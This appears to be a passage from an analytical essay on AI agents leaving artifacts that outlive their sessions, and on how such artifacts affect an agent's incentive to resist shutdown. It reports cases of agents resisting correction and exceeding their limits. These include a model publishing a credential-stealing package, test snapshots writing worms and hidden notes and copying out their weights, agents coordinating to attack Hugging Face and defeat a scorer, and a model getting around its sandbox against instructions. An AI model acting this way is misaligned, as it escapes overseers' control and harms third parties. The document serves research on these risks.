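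The revised figure is the better one to use. It makes the episode a poor example of a process that outlives its purpose, because the conversation lasted an hour and the agents removed something they had set up. Even on the first account, 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, so the agents would have been silent most of the time. Both versions include the two endless scripts and Flux's indefinite job.

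Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to measure how often they do. They also found that agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to, and many of the jobs did not run until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February. The case study is therefore evidence that an agent may choose a permanent mechanism when asked to keep watch, but it is little evidence that agents leave such mechanisms everywhere.

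A site that sides with OpenClaw's maintainers, openclaw-report.pages.dev, attributes three complaints about the study to two of them, Peter Steinberger and Vignesh. The complaints are that the researchers opened a personal assistant meant for a single user to a group of people, some of them hostile, didn't compare OpenClaw with similar products, and connected the agents to Moltbook, which the maintainers regarded as a known insecure configuration. In their revised text, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they removed default restrictions on tools and didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent.

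The objection is strong against the cases in which strangers obtained private data, because the recommended setup would have kept the strangers out. It is weaker against the endless scripts, because an owner could have made the same request about the file, and nothing in it was obviously hostile. An ordinary instruction to check e-mail and reply when appropriate caused a similar fault during the study, when the agent answered the same messages again and again because nobody had told it when to stop. The complaint about missing comparisons does apply here, since without them nobody can tell whether the fault lies with OpenClaw, the models or agents in general.

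### Agents that companies have stopped using

Two weeks is too short to show how long such artifacts survive. The 2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report from the security company Arrakis covers thousands of agents in customers' live systems over twelve weeks. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections to company systems.

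Most of these agents had a machine, credentials and someone paying for them, and lacked only a trigger. An outsider could have supplied one for about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending an unsigned webhook, a message to a web address from a sender the agent can't verify. If that share holds for all agents idle for at least 60 days, about 19 of every 100 enabled agents had been idle that long and could have been started by an outsider. Of all the agents in the study, 19% had keys in their settings that never expired (the second column of the hazard table).

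Arrakis sells security and studied its own customers, so it has an interest in alarming results and its sample may not be typical. The 180-day figure is safer than the 60-day one, because an agent that runs once a quarter counts as idle at 60 days even though it works as intended. The agents were tools that companies had deployed, and nothing suggests that other agents had left them behind at the end of a session.

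Nor is 76% a survival rate, because Arrakis counted agents that companies still had enabled and couldn't count those they had already removed. The two idleness figures do permit a rough estimate. Of the agents idle for at least 60 days, 58% had been idle for at least 180. Suppose companies had stopped using agents at a steady pace, and every idle agent had the same daily chance of leaving the group because somebody removed it or ran it again. The hazard rate would then be

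$$h = \frac{\ln(76/44)}{120} \approx 0.0046 \text{ per day}$$

and an agent that fell idle would remain available for about 220 days on average. The true figure is probably higher. Companies have adopted agents rapidly, so the idle group contains fewer old agents than it would at a steady pace, and the formula mistakes this shortage for removals. Some agents also left the group by running again, which means that companies removed them more slowly still.

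Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. In terms of the four requirements, the company keeps supplying a machine, credentials and money by default, and it is nobody's job to decide to stop supplying any of them.

### A package that lasted an hour

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a misconfigured test. The package was available for about an hour on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them. The package's code sent that company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up.

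The package was a fixed program that ran when strangers installed it on their own machines. The security company's installation also gave it access to credentials. The agent had to act only once to reach all 15 systems. The agent was still running when the installations began, so the incident shows an artifact working without further help from its author, but not one outliving its author's session.

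PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, without any action by its maker. Anthropic learned of it only later, when it reviewed records of past tests in July. Removal from the registry prevents new downloads but doesn't delete copies people already have, and stolen credentials keep working until their owner changes them.

The difference between an hour and 220 days probably depends more on where the artifacts were than on what they were. PyPI checks strangers' uploads because it expects some to be harmful. Few companies check their own servers in the same way for agents that an employee set up for a good reason.

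### Zittrain's warning about forgotten agents

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, warned in 2024 that an agent can keep running after it has served its purpose because nobody is thinking about it any more. This can happen even if its maker meant no harm and the agent does not resist being turned off. Zittrain made the argument in an article for The Atlantic, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, and discussed it in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an episode of the Lawfare podcast.

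Arrakis's figures fit the part about attention well, since large numbers of agents stayed enabled long after anyone had last used them. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, suggests why the problem may be worse when an agent sets up the task. People who ask for a weekly task expect it to stay useful, so if the agent asks when it should end, they tell it to leave the task running. They also never learn where the task is. Someone who set up a recurring message by hand would have had to learn the system, and so would know what they had created and where to find it.

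There is less evidence that agents keep working after everyone has forgotten them, and none of these cases shows one doing so for months. The dormant agents in Arrakis's sample were not running, and the danger was that someone else might start them. Mandiant's accounting agent did a great deal of damage, but it did so within an hour, at a company that was using it. PyPI removed the malicious package almost immediately.

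This may be because such cases are hard to find. Arrakis measured attention by the date of an agent's last run, which works for an agent that a person has to start but not for one that a scheduler starts, because scheduled runs continue whether or not anyone looks at the results. To measure what Zittrain described, somebody would also have to record when a person last looked at an agent's output.

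An artifact can be forgotten even if it has little autonomy. Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents* (2024) quotes Zittrain comparing agents to dials that run from 0 to 11, with higher settings meaning a more agentic system. The nightly job would sit close to 0 because it makes no choices. But Arrakis's method would count it among the active 24% every day it ran, even if nobody at the company remembered it.

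## How each kind changes the argument that agents will seek to persist

A working artifact weakens the argument that agents will seek to persist, because it can carry on some of the agent's work. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a restatement of the argument, still assumes that in nearly all futures where a system's goal is achieved, the system is working at the time. How well that assumption holds depends on how much of the work only the agent can do, which differs for notes, pull requests and running services.

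### A goal worth 1 point a day

A small constructed model, with invented numbers, gives a rough idea of how large these differences could be. Suppose an agent's goal yields 1 point for every day on which someone or something fully pursues it. The first day after the session counts in full, and each later day counts 0.95 times as much as the day before. If the agent goes on working for ever, the total is

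$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20$$

At this rate, a day two weeks away counts about half as much as the first day, and a day three months away about 1% as much.

An operative artifact does a share $w$ of the work and has a daily hazard rate $h$. With a discount factor $\delta$, which is 0.95 here, its value is

$$V = \frac{w}{1-\delta(1-h)}$$

A web service that does 0.3 of the work and has a 5% daily hazard is therefore worth 0.3/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or about 3.1 points. It keeps this value even if the company retires the agent tonight.

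Suppose a pull request has a 60% chance of being merged and, once merged, does 0.2 of the work with a 1% daily hazard. Its value is 0.6 × 0.2/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99), or about 2.0, if the decision is immediate, and 1.2 if it takes ten days. The merged code does less each day than the service, but it lasts 100 days on average instead of 20.

Suppose the agent instead leaves a note, and later sessions know nothing about the goal unless they read it. They find the note with probability 0.8. If they find it, they follow it with probability 0.7 and pursue the goal fully from then on. The note is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 20, or 11.2, if the company keeps running sessions, and nothing if it stops.

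### Substitutes and complements

An agent's stake in continuing is the value of the future in which it continues minus the value of the future in which it stops. An artifact is a substitute for the agent if it lowers this stake and a complement if it raises it. The change in the stake from leaving artifact $a$ is

$$\Delta(a) = \big[V(\text{on},a)-V(\text{off},a)\big]-\big[V(\text{on})-V(\text{off})\big]$$

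If an agent keeps its goal for as long as it runs and could do all the work itself, the service adds nothing while the agent is running, so continuing is still worth 20. But stopping is now worth 3.1 instead of 0, so the stake falls to 16.9. The service, like the pull request, is a substitute for the agent's continued running.

The note has the opposite effect. Later sessions pursue the goal only if they have the note, so leaving it raises the first session's stake in whether the company runs them from zero to 11.2.

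```
█ value that remains if the agent or its later sessions stop
░ value lost if they stop (the stake)
Each block is about 1 point.
```

An agent that keeps its goal
  leaves nothing         ░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░    0.0 + 20.0
  leaves a pull request  ██░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░    2.0 + 18.0
  leaves a service       ███░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░    3.1 + 16.9
  leaves both            █████░░░░░░░░░░░░░░░    5.1 + 14.9

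Later sessions that don't know the goal
  no artifact                                    0.0 +  0.0
  a note                 ░░░░░░░░░░░            0.0 + 11.2
  a note and a service   ███░░░░░░░░░           3.1 +  9.5
```

The note gives the agent a reason to preserve the series of sessions rather than any one session. Preserving the series would require the company to keep paying for agents and to keep the setting that loads the file.

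The service gives the agent a reason to protect and fund it. Halving the hazard to 2.5% a day would raise the service's value from 3.1 to 4.1, so an agent about to be retired would gain about 1 point from a password that lasts longer or hosting paid for in advance. An agent certain to continue would gain nothing, because it could do the work itself. The service is therefore a kind of insurance, worth about 0.3 to an agent with a 10% chance of being retired tonight and 3.1 once the company has announced the retirement.

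These results assume a goal that can be fully met. Once the sales totals are correct, they can't be improved, so the service can only do work that the agent would otherwise have done. If the goal were to earn as much money as possible, the service's 0.3 a day could add to the agent's 1. Continuing would then be worth 23.1 and stopping 3.1, so the stake would again be 20. An operative artifact would give an agent with an open-ended goal something to protect, but it wouldn't reduce the value of the agent's own survival.

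### What a smaller stake changes

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. His first theorem concerns cases in which the agent loses nothing by interfering. If the agent meets six conditions on its preferences and planning, and even slightly prefers the future in which it keeps running, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. Lowering the stake from 20 to 16.9 therefore makes no difference in such cases.

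When interfering means giving up some work, the size of the stake can change whether an agent interferes. Suppose interfering lowers the chance that someone will press the button from 50% to 10%. Interfering is then worth 0.4 × 20, or 8.0 points, to an agent that has left nothing behind, and 6.8 points to one that has left the service. If interfering means losing 7 points' worth of work, only the agent without a service will do it. If the loss is below 6.8 points, both agents will interfere, and if it is above 8.0, neither will.

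The agent's stake also depends on what the company turns off. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment of the shutdown problem, counts an AI system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too. If the company turned off both the agent and the service, the 3.1 points would be lost too, and the agent would again have 20 at stake. The agent therefore has more reason to resist a complete shutdown than one that leaves its service running.

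A stake is still only one consideration among several. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that cares about what its users want could likewise let them turn it off, even with 16.9 points at stake.

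*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a companion paper, adds that a request to shut down is itself evidence, because people who ask an agent to stop may know that its work is causing harm. Suppose the request convinces the agent that there is a 60% chance that its work does 1 point of harm a day instead of 1 point of good. Continuing then has an expected value of −4, so the agent prefers to stop. But if the service rests on the same mistake, its expected value is also negative, about −0.6, so an agent that stops for this reason should take the service down first.

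### Shutdown as a dead end

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to prove that most goals favour staying on. As Thorstad explains it, the proof works roughly as follows:

1. An agent in a small virtual world can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down. Each room contains several states, but shutdown is a single state that leads only back to itself.
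2. Each state has a reward, which the agent collects whenever it is there.
3. Turner and colleagues consider every way of swapping the rewards between states.
4. At least as many of these arrangements favour entering a room as favour shutting down, because the rooms offer more options. This holds at any discount rate.

Such a model can represent an artifact as part of the reward of the shutdown state. A service that did 0.3 of the work and never failed would give the agent a reward of 0.3 at every step after shutdown. In one of Thorstad's examples, the shutdown state has a reward of 3 and no other state has more than 2, so the agent shuts itself down.

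If the agent could choose which artifact to leave before stopping, there would be several shutdown states instead of one, so more ways of assigning rewards would favour stopping. Staying on would usually still have the advantage, because an agent that keeps running can leave the same artifacts and do other things too.

Thorstad doubts that counting arrangements of rewards predicts much about what agents will do. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements favour entering it, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If agents would see Dreamland as little different from being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour. He also points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has, regardless of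 what it would have done under other arrangements.

### A service that needs maintenance

A service can also give the agent a new reason to continue. Suppose the company has withdrawn the agent's own access to the sales data, so later sessions can no longer correct totals themselves. They can still restart the service, renew its password and repair it after software updates. If this maintenance cuts the hazard from 5% to 1% a day, the service is worth

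$$\frac{0.3}{1-0.95\times0.99} \approx 5.0$$

These sessions add about 2.0 points with the service (5.0 minus 3.1, subtracted before rounding), but would have no work to do toward the goal without it. The service has become a complement to these sessions, so the agent again has a reason to continue.

That stake disappears if someone else will maintain the service, as the company's programmers may do once other programs depend on it. The agent then gains more from making the service useful than from surviving to maintain it.

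Maintenance is easier if the artifact is built for it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) predicts that advanced agents will, in most situations, build only sub-agents they keep some control over, even if the controls use more resources. An agent that can stop a sub-agent and give it a new target can expect to achieve more. The paper relies on this incentive to ensure that sub-agents obey shutdown commands.

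But the builder has this incentive only if it expects to be there to use the controls. An agent that knows the company will retire it tonight gains nothing from a stop function that only it would use, and a program without one is simpler to write.

### More and less patient agents

An agent with a lower discount factor gives less weight to distant days. The table keeps every other number in the model the same.

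| | Discount factor 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing for ever | 10.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Service, if the agent stops | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Share of the agent's value that the service replaces | 21% | 15% | 5% |
| Pull request | 1.1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Note, if sessions continue | 5.6 | 11.2 | 56.0 |
| Added value of maintaining the service | 0.7 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

An agent that discounts the future more heavily has less at stake in continuing, as every value is reduced. But the service becomes a better replacement for the agent, because it does most of its work in its first few weeks and an impatient agent cares little about later ones. A patient agent loses much more when the service fails, so it has more reason to maintain the service and would rather have the merged code, which does less each day but lasts longer.

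Thornley's third theorem makes the connection between patience and shutdown precise. He calls an agent minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept slightly less today in return for enough more later. Suppose such an agent also prefers carrying on as usual to being shut down tomorrow. Since it prefers accepting less today for more later to carrying on as usual, it must also prefer that trade to shutdown if its preferences are consistent. It will therefore make some sacrifice to keep running, and a more patient agent will make a larger one. If the agent instead prefers shutdown, it will make a sacrifice to be shut down, by the same reasoning.

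Thornley represents each possible future as a list of what the agent achieves at each step until shutdown. He assumes that the agent is indifferent between two futures with the same list. But an agent with a beyond-session goal would care if only one of them left a working service behind. To cover such an agent, the lists would need entries for the days after shutdown, though the argument would still apply to any agent that preferred to continue.

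Heavy discounting does not by itself make an agent safe. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that if a behaviour is optimal under one discount rate, a designer can make it optimal under another by changing the rewards. An impatient agent with the wrong rewards could therefore resist shutdown as a patient one does.

### Later sessions that already share the goal

The note was worth 11.2 because later sessions would otherwise have known nothing about the goal. But the company might give every session the same instructions, or training might have given the model a lasting goal. Let $q$ be the probability that later sessions pursue the goal without the note. If the company keeps running them, the note adds

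$$20(1-q)\times0.8\times0.7 = 11.2(1-q)$$

If $q$ is 0.5, the note raises the value of the line of sessions from 10 to 15.6. If $q$ is 1, the line is worth 20 with or without the note, so the agent has a strong reason to preserve the line even if it never writes a note.

A note can still help sessions that share the goal if it contains knowledge they lack. Suppose every later session wants the totals to be right, but a session without the note has to rediscover the cause of the errors and gets only half the work done. The figures are again 10 without the note and 15.6 with it.

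The service has the opposite pattern. If later sessions would never pursue the goal, there is no work for the service to replace. If they certainly would, it replaces 3.1 points' worth. So for agents whose goals come from their weights or standing instructions, notes matter less to the persistence argument and operative artifacts matter more.

### Agents with no goal beyond the session

All these values are zero for an agent that cares only about what happens before its session ends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent to meet this condition. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and it works in episodes:

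1. A human operator shuts herself in a sealed room with the computer. The agent prints text on a screen, and she types replies and gives rewards.
2. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
3. If she presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
4. The agent's text can affect the outside world only once she has left, when its rewards for the episode are already fixed.

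Suppose the agent persuaded the operator to go home and start a web service. The service might run for years, but it couldn't add to that episode's reward. Power in the outside world is useless to the agent for the same reason.

Cohen and colleagues point out a loophole in their design that involves an operative artifact. The agent might come to believe that the number stored in the computer's memory is what counts, not the reward the operator intended. It could then try to trick her into starting a process, after she leaves, that tampers with the stored number. That process would seem able to change the reward for an earlier episode.

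Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and an agent that plans with such a model has no reason to influence the outside world. They prove that the agent will probably settle on a harmless model eventually if the penalty on memory is strong enough. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate but harmful model needs more memory than a true one. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and nobody could run the full algorithm in practice.

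The construction shows that an agent can be highly capable and have no reason to outlast its session. Ordinary coding agents, however, work on live systems, and the company in the example explicitly asked for totals that stay correct. An agent with no goal beyond its session may still start a permanent service because that is the easiest way to finish its current task. The service then keeps running, even though the agent has no reason to preserve it or itself.

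Another approach is to train agents not to care how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents collected coins on a grid. In his simplified example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button because it can then reach more coins. Cullen and colleagues instead reward agents for choosing short and long runs about equally often and for collecting as many coins as they can in each. Thorstad objects that such an agent will often choose the short run even when the long one offers far more coins.

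In the model, an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to keep itself running. But if it knows that it will stop tonight, it may still prefer its service to run tomorrow, if its goal covers the time after it stops. This kind of training could therefore remove the reason to resist shutdown but leave the reason to build operative artifacts. The coin experiments, as Thorstad describes them, don't test this, because an agent can't collect coins after it has stopped.

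### Artifacts that pursue the goal crudely

A fixed program can't adapt to a change of currency, so it may pursue the goal too crudely to count as a replacement for the agent. The model allows for some crudeness by assigning the service only 0.3 of the work, but it assumes that this share stays useful.

Suppose instead that each day there is a 5% chance that a change in the business makes the service's rule wrong. From then on, it does as much harm each day as it used to do good. Let $a=0.95(1-h)$, and let $x$ be the daily chance that the rule stays right, here 0.95. The service is then worth

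$$0.3\left(\frac{2}{1-ax}-\frac{1}{1-a}\right)$$

With the original 5% hazard, this comes to 1.1, down from 3.1. If the hazard falls to 1% and nobody updates the rule, the value drops to 0.6, because the service spends more of its life doing harm. An agent that expected to be retired and expected its circumstances to change this fast would do better to give the service an early expiry date than to protect it from failure.

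The objection therefore holds when conditions change quickly. It also strengthens the case for the agent continuing, since a later session with good judgement could keep the rule correct and restore the service's value to 3.1. In a stable business, a crude program can replace part of the agent's work for a long time.

The argument also depends on the kind of goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin argues that the convergence argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. He examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and thinks that neither supports the dangerous form of the argument. In the model here, half as much work is worth half as many points. If the company's goal were instead a full year without a wrong total, a service that caught 30% of the errors might leave the chance of success close to zero,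 and so be worth almost nothing.

A result in Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points the same way. Tarsney partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, and he uses a framework that doesn't assume discounted rewards. But he also proves that no measure of power can correctly rank every pair of situations for agents with unknown goals. His proof compares two options, which with ten possible outcomes are:

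- The agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
- The agent can choose one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the others.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers to rule that one out, because doing so raises its chance of being satisfied from 11 in 12 to certainty. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers to raise its chance of getting it from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4.

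A simple program is often good at preventing a known failure, so it can replace an agent that only needs to avoid a few bad outcomes, such as badly wrong totals. Such a program is often poor at bringing about a rare success, so an agent that needs something difficult and new to happen still has a strong reason to persist.

### Sessions with no common interest

A session that ends tonight will gain nothing from one that starts tomorrow, which may have a different task, so the first may seem to have no reason to preserve the second.

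The argument only requires the first session to care about a result, such as correct totals, that a later session might bring about. The sessions don't have to care about each other. People leave instructions for their executors on the same basis. The model accounts for the later session's lack of interest in the 0.7 probability that the session follows the note. If that probability were 0.1, the note would be worth 1.6 instead of 11.2.

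*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, strengthens the objection. It argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. If this is right, a later session that reads the note and decides to do something else isn't being irrational, so the earlier session can't rely on rationality to make later sessions pursue its goal. While it has the goal, it may still act to make the goal more likely to be achieved later, for example by writing a persuasive note or setting up a service that works toward the goal without later sessions' cooperation.

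With the original numbers, the service becomes the better choice if the chance that later sessions follow the note falls below about 19%, or if the chance that the company keeps running sessions falls below about 27%. An agent that distrusts its successors therefore has less reason to preserve them and more reason to leave an operative artifact. Gallow's finding that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less up to chance may support this, since a script depends less on its reader than a note does.

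A line of short-lived controllers can also come to preserve something that none of them has as a goal. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a body steered by a series of very small controllers, which took turns. Each controller had a limited lifetime that ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a slightly altered copy of a surviving one took over. No controller received a goal or a reward. In one of the simulated worlds, the starting population spent 3% of its time near food, and this share rose to between 68% and 86% in three runs.

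Selection produced this result, because controllers that kept the body near food had more time to leave copies. Notes could undergo similar selection if sessions copied some lines into new files and dropped others. Lines that led the company to run more sessions would have more chances to be copied, whatever the agent's goals in any session. Shkolnikov's controllers had at most twenty adjustable numbers each, and he says the results don't establish self-preservation by an individual controller.

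## Evidence on why agents leave artifacts behind

An agent with a distant goal may have a reason to leave a note or a service behind, but an artifact that outlives its session doesn't prove that the agent had such a goal. There are three common explanations:

- The task required it. The company in the sales example asked for totals that stay right, so the agent scheduled a nightly job.
- Nobody cleaned up. The agent copied the sales database to test its fix, and the copy is still on the server a month later.
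- The agent meant its influence to last. It wanted something to go on happening after the session that nobody had asked for.

For short, these are task, neglect and intent, and more than one can apply to the same artifact. The endless scripts in *Agents of Chaos* existed because a researcher asked the agent to keep watch, and they kept running because nobody stopped them. Intent doesn't imply self-preservation, since an agent can intend for a script to keep running without intending to run again itself.

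### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the agent in the sales example also left a small program that checks every hour whether the nightly job is still on the schedule and restores it if it isn't. The program looks like an attempt to stop people from removing the job, but the company wanted lasting accuracy, and the agent may have written the program because the scheduler kept losing entries during the session. To test these explanations, someone could repeat the session with one change at a time and see what the agent does with the program.

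| Change to the session | Task | Neglect | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company asks for a single correction only | Doesn't write it | Writes it if the scheduler misbehaves, and leaves it | Writes it anyway |
| The agent gets a final step for removing what nobody needs | Keeps it and explains why | Removes it | Keeps it, perhaps out of sight |
| The agent learns that the company will erase the server tonight | Tells the company | Does nothing | Puts a copy somewhere else |

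Asking for a single correction rules out the task as the reason the agent left the program, and including a cleanup step rules out neglect. Intent is the likely explanation only if the program remains when both changes are made.

After a real incident, investigators usually have one set of events and the agent's own written reasoning. Looking for concealment can mislead them when agents rarely leave artifacts on purpose. Suppose agents leave 5 of every 1,000 artifacts on purpose and hide 4 of those 5. If 20 of the other 995 are in hidden folders for ordinary reasons, as many programs' settings are, only 4 of the 24 hidden artifacts, or one in six, were left on purpose.

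### Worms and hidden notes in tests of Claude Opus 4

The best-known evidence of intent is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside testing group, to examine an early version of Opus 4, saved partway through training. Apollo found instances in which this version tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents, and left hidden notes to future instances of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions.

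A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, so a working one would be an operative artifact. The notes were informational. Apollo judged that all these attempts would probably have failed in practice. One difficulty with the notes is that hiding them from a developer also hides them from the later session, unless something leads that session to them.

The prompts contributed heavily to these findings. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Anthropic attributes the findings largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, which Anthropic had not yet corrected. It also says that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", make the absolute level of risk hard to judge. It still found the increase over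 Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning, and Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot at all.

The worms and notes therefore show intent of a limited kind. The model meant its influence to last, but in most of the tests it was pursuing a goal that the prompt had just given it, along with an instruction to let nothing stand in the way. These results provide little evidence about whether the model has lasting goals of its own.

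Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, but it believed the model behaved roughly like its other deployed models, based on similar scenarios in its own audits.

Some of Anthropic's own tests give more direct evidence of why models leave notes. In one fictional scenario, the model found evidence that its creators were about to retrain it for a Russian mercenary group. It copied its weights to an outside server, then wrote a log of its reasons, which it described as documentation for future instances. But Anthropic saw such copying only a few times, and says the scenario stretched the limits of plausibility.

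Another scenario tested how the model responds to a note it reads. The model read in its system prompt that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers without permission, and that a progress file recorded its earlier efforts. It then read the file and carried on without questioning what it was doing. Anthropic regards this as too much deference to the user, in this case a past instance of the model. Anthropic added specific training against this behaviour only very late, so it was still largely present in the final model.

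However, models generally avoided starting such an escape. A note can thus lead a session to continue something it would not have started, and one unusual session could lead a series of ordinary ones to continue its work. Anthropic thought its security was good enough to stop a real escape by a model of this ability.

The early snapshots also provide some evidence that old text can influence a new model through training. Some of them took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's earlier experiments, probably because the training data included about 150,000 public transcripts of it, far more text than a single stray note. The effect was unintended, and Anthropic largely eliminated it.

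### The message board in the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, wrote to one another on a far larger scale and without being prompted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the case at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

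On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and an agent assigned one of these posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

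The board was an informational artifact, but it avoided most of the obstacles that keep an ordinary notes file from having an effect, because its readers were running at the same time as its writers, often had the same problem, and could act immediately. Readers could also ask the writer a question and get an answer, which a later session can't do.

The board's messages also remained available to newcomers. OpenAI launched further groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many joined the board. The board's founder gave a dossier of earlier research to one agent that found the board about ten hours after it began. That agent then became a main coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it.

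METR concludes that the agents with impossible tasks wanted a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The attack grew out of that effort, and seems to have been meant mainly to reveal how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so much of the agents' work went into defeating one that didn't exist.

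The best explanation for why the agents left artifacts is that doing so served their task, although they pursued it in a way that nobody wanted. They built a shared memory because it helped them get a passing score, which would have been worthless to them after the evaluation. However, some agents joined experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, in order to produce information for the others. This is hard to describe as self-preservation, but it does amount to wanting an influence beyond their own sessions.

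The agents didn't all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong page, includes the reasoning of one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

The records provide limited evidence about motives. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read much of them. A small part of the communication was missing, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The agents had also disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

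### A closed pull request that others copied

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a simpler case, disclosed the same month. An internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, was taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments made during training.

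OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions ask for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a way around the restriction. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when the sandbox blocked them.

The model seems to have had the mundane goal of submitting its result the way the contest prescribed. This again suggests that its behavior came from the task rather than from intent. The conflict between the two sets of instructions may explain why the model chose GitHub, but it doesn't explain well why the model spent an hour getting past a barrier.

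OpenAI closed the request quickly, so none of the code was merged, but several contestants had already seen it. The next six records, which ran from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, all cite the request. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which read the request and used its method while another company was evaluating it on the contest.

Although the request failed as a pending artifact, it succeeded as an informational one, and its readers included people and a competitor's model. It stayed influential even though OpenAI had withdrawn it and nothing in the company's account suggests that the model had planned for anyone to copy it. An artifact's lasting effect therefore doesn't show how much its author wanted it to have one.

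OpenAI says that its models had become worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi doubts that forgetting was the main problem. On this view, the model's goal overrode its instructions and the user's clear wishes, and better memory would address only part of the problem.

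### Hidden notes in 240 support-desk runs

Incidents show what agents can do, but we need repeated tests to estimate how often they do it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. Each task also had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

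In one of the tasks, the agent has to resolve support tickets and use an approved queue to pass on anything that tomorrow's shift needs. The shortcut is to leave hidden notes on the machine for future sessions. The *Instrumental Choices* project page counts 2 cases in 240 runs, but in one of them Kimi K2.6 had instead stopped a background program so that the handoff tool would work locally, so at most one run left a hidden note. If the runs were independent, a true rate of up to about 2% would still be compatible with this result. Agents also had little need for a secret way to reach tomorrow's session, because the approved queue gave them a legitimate one.

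Across all seven tasks, agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these.

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official route | +15.7 |
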